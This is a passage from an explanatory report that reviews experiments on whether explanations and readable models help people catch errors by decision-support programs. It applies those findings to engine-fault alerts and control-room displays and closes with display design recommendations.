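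From the later experiments, the researchers conclude that the clear model's weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd apartment. In one experiment, participants made their own estimate of every apartment before seeing the model, and people with the clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, the clear model's disadvantage almost disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Consistent with this explanation, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's estimates and the least accurate on ordinary apartments.

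An engine operator differs from these participants in training and motivation, and would probably find an absurd combination of engine readings more striking than an apartment with too many bathrooms. But an operator reading 23 indicators has far more to distract them than the participants did with eight weights.

### Whether people and programs do better together

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the program would have done better still on its own. In one, people caught 51% of fake hotel reviews alone and 75% with help, but the program scored 87% without them. In such a study, anything that persuades people to agree with the program raises their score, whether or not they understand it. (These figures are overall accuracy on a mixture of real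 and fake reviews.)

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and programs did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone saw the program's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

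On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the program scored 84%. Together they scored 89%, so each made up for some of the other's mistakes. With explanations added, the score was 88%, which is not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, people and the program together also did better than either alone, and explanations again brought no significant improvement.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the program's answer made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases. This overreliance defeats the purpose of having an operator check the program.

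On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5 points better than people without them when the program was wrong. People could easily spot most of the program's mistakes on these reviews, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Some wrote that they stopped trusting the program after it misled them a couple of times.

These explanations were post hoc, so they may not show how the program reached its answers. The researchers had avoided this problem in a pilot with 150 people on beer reviews, which used logistic regression, a readable model, and took the highlighted words directly from its weights. Explanations still didn't improve overall accuracy. Explaining the predicted answer again helped slightly when the program was right and hurt when it was wrong. So accurate explanations can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

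Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the program's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues sorted a sample of participants' comments, and only 5% of the people who had explanations described using them this way. Others used the highlighted words to read faster.

### Doctors and a biased program

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians rather than online participants, who have little at stake and no special training. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases included a program's assessment, and some of those programs were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

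Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that each assessment was based on. For the biased program, the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, so an attentive doctor could have noticed the problem. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Help | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound program | +2.9 points |
| Sound program with heat maps | +4.4 points |
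| Biased program | −11.3 points |
| Biased program with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased program lowered doctors' accuracy by 11 points. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, and even that could be due to chance, so a hospital could not have relied on its doctors to filter out the bias. The harm from a bad program was several times as large as the benefit from a good one.

Heat maps are poor explanations, as Rudin's example of the husky and the flute illustrates. A readable model might have done better, because a table entry such as "age over 80: +4 points for pneumonia" is much easier to question than a coloured patch on an X-ray. The study doesn't test that, but it does show that professional training alone doesn't protect people from overreliance.

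### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a program's help. Explanations made no difference when the mazes were easy. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the program's answer quick to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They also accepted fewer when the researchers paid them more for being right.

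The researchers attribute this to how people weigh effort against benefit. People can solve the problem themselves, check the program's answer or accept it unchecked. They will check only if checking is worth the effort, so an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

Mazes have an advantage here, because anyone who follows a wrong route will see it run into a wall. The highlighted words in a beer review can't be checked this way, since a reader can see that the program counted "refreshing" as positive and still not know whether the reviewer liked the beer.

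Engine alerts can be of either kind, depending on what the program shows. "The U test contributed 6.55 points" is like the highlighted word, because it is true but doesn't help the operator judge whether the engine is faulty. "Turbine temperature jumped on 12 March", next to a plot of the residuals, is more like the maze, because the operator can see in seconds whether the temperature jumped, whether the jump coincides with a sensor replacement, and whether the other readings moved with it. This suggests that Snecma's indicators are more useful to an operator for finding the right plots than as a calculation to follow.

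### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Experiments on explanations usually show people a wrong answer every few minutes, but engine operators mostly see false alerts and hardly ever see a genuine one. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered about a quarter of them.

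When faults are rare, operators who matched would miss most of them. In the earlier example with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 9% of alerts are genuine, so an operator who picked 9% of alerts at random would follow up only about eight of the 96 real faults. No company would let operators ignore so many alerts, but an operator who has to look at every alert can still match by only glancing at most of them.

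Researchers distinguish compliance with a warning system, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance on it, which is trusting that all is well when the alarm is silent. Missed faults mainly reduce reliance, so operators keep checking the raw data themselves. False alarms reduce compliance. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) found that false alarms could also reduce reliance, and that they hurt overall performance more than misses did.

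Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 20 studies to estimate how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to help. They found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. People who were already busy depended on the aid more, even when they would have done better without it.

That threshold is easy to misuse, because reliability here means the share of the aid's judgements that are right, and participants in such experiments typically deal with events far more frequent than engine faults. On a real fleet, where faults are rare, the early Snecma classifier, with its 30% false-alarm rate, would be right about 70% of the time and so would just reach the threshold, although nearly all of its alerts would be false.

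Readable reasons could help operators dismiss false alerts based on evidence instead of habit. An operator who sees that an alert rests on a single F test, triggered by two odd readings, can close it quickly and spend the half hour on a more promising one. None of the experiments above tested whether readable reasons help operators choose among alerts, since they measured whether people accepted or rejected one answer at a time.

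### Four uses of a readable model

People who argue for readable models often have different uses in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

The Snecma group emphasises **catching errors at the moment of decision**. This use has the most direct evidence, which is mostly discouraging. Clear weights made people slightly worse at correcting a bad estimate, explanations made people agree more often with wrong answers, and heat maps barely protected doctors from a biased program. The maze experiments show that explanations can help when people can easily check them against something outside the model. So a company can't assume that its operators will catch errors because they can read the classifier. It has to show that they do by testing its own display with wrong alerts included.

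Some indirect evidence suggests that readable models help with training. People who saw a small, clear model could predict its output much better, and a trainee who knows what a classifier will do is better prepared to work with it. But the participants who learned to distrust the program on the book reviews did so because they found out after every answer whether it was right. Engine operators may wait months to learn the outcome of an alert, and may never learn it if they dismissed the alert. Practising on past cases with known outcomes would give trainees feedback after each answer.

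In the formaldehyde plant study, Abbas and colleagues suggest the assistant for junior operators. Among the few participants whose habits they describe individually, the one with the least industry experience relied on it most. But if the assistant lowers awareness of the plant, the risk is greatest for beginners who use it before they have learned to diagnose faults themselves.

There is hardly any experimental evidence on whether readable models help **later investigation**, and the argument that they do is mostly logical. After a missed fault, an investigator with the stored readings and the right version of a naive Bayes classifier can recalculate every point and see exactly why the model classified the engine as healthy. With a neural network, the investigator would have to rely on a post hoc explanation. Investigators also have days or weeks, so the overload that troubled the apartment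 buyers matters much less. But the stored calculation won't explain why the operator agreed with it, so investigators also need a record of what the operator saw and did, like the simulator logs in the plant experiment.

The best-supported use of readable models is helping engineers repair faults in a model or its data, although the evidence comes from case histories, not controlled trials. Reading the rules exposed the dangerous asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, and reading the models helped Rudin's team find errors in the records of New York's power grid. In both cases, specialists had time to study the whole model and knew the subject well enough to recognise implausible patterns or records.

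Explanations can mislead engineers too. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. A sensible precaution is for engineers to write down which patterns they expect before they look at the model, so that they don't trust a table just because it looks plausible.

The four uses also require different information from a model. Engineers and investigators need all 23 indicators with their exact probabilities, while operators need a few facts they can check, and the full table may get in their way. One classifier can serve both groups if the company builds two displays.

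### Designing the operator's display

**A display should show few items.** Members of the public did well with two weights, but eight were too many. Trained operators can presumably handle more, but no experiment above supports showing them 23 or 30 items. Most of Snecma's 23 indicators are versions of one test, so a display could show one line for each kind of change, with the strongest evidence first and the full list one click away. It should also show the strongest evidence against the alert, because a display that lists only reasons for a fault will make people agree with the alert.

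Warnings should use the operator's words. "Compressor efficiency fell by 2% over the last ten flights" is clearer to an operator than "confu(2,3) positive" and shows where to look. Names matter under pressure, and *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some plant participants opened the wrong procedure because they had misread the name of an alarm. Others were unsure what their actions would achieve, decided that the actions weren't working and tried something else. A display can prevent some of these problems by stating what should happen next and when, for example "pressure should start to rise within two minutes".

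A one-line note pointing out the unusual apartment helped more than showing all the weights. A monitoring program can write such a note automatically when an engine's combination of readings is rare in the training data. The note would also warn the operator that naive Bayes tends to give confident labels to faults absent from that data.

In Bansal's study, showing the program's confidence worked as well as explaining its answer, and some participants set themselves a rule, such as accepting any answer above 85%. Such a rule is reliable only if the percentages are accurate. Near-duplicate indicators can make naive Bayes assign almost 100% confidence to an alert that is probably false, and an operator with an 85% rule would accept every such alert. Recalibrating the classifier may therefore help operators more than any explanation.

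The display should suit the time available. Some plant participants used the assistant only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* recommends the assistant under time pressure and the traditional procedures otherwise. Plant operators with minutes to act need to see the recommended action first, with one or two reasons they can check beside it.

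When an engine operator has until the next day to decide, the program could show the plots first, ask for the operator's opinion, and only then reveal its own verdict. The apartment experiments support this order, because people who had made their own estimates first were better at correcting the clear model. However, that experiment also differed from the others in its training and in the order of the apartments, so the improvement may have other causes. The extra step also takes time on every false alert, so a company might reserve it for alerts that could lead to removing an engine from the wing.

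The assistant and the on-screen procedures gave overlapping advice, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the assistant. Several others didn't notice at first that the assistant had made a suggestion. Designers can avoid both problems by putting the advice inside the procedure, at the step it applies to.

Dangerous controls should look different from ordinary ones. On one screen of the plant simulator, the buttons for closing the window and shutting down the plant were both blue, and a participant who wanted to close the window pressed the shutdown button instead.
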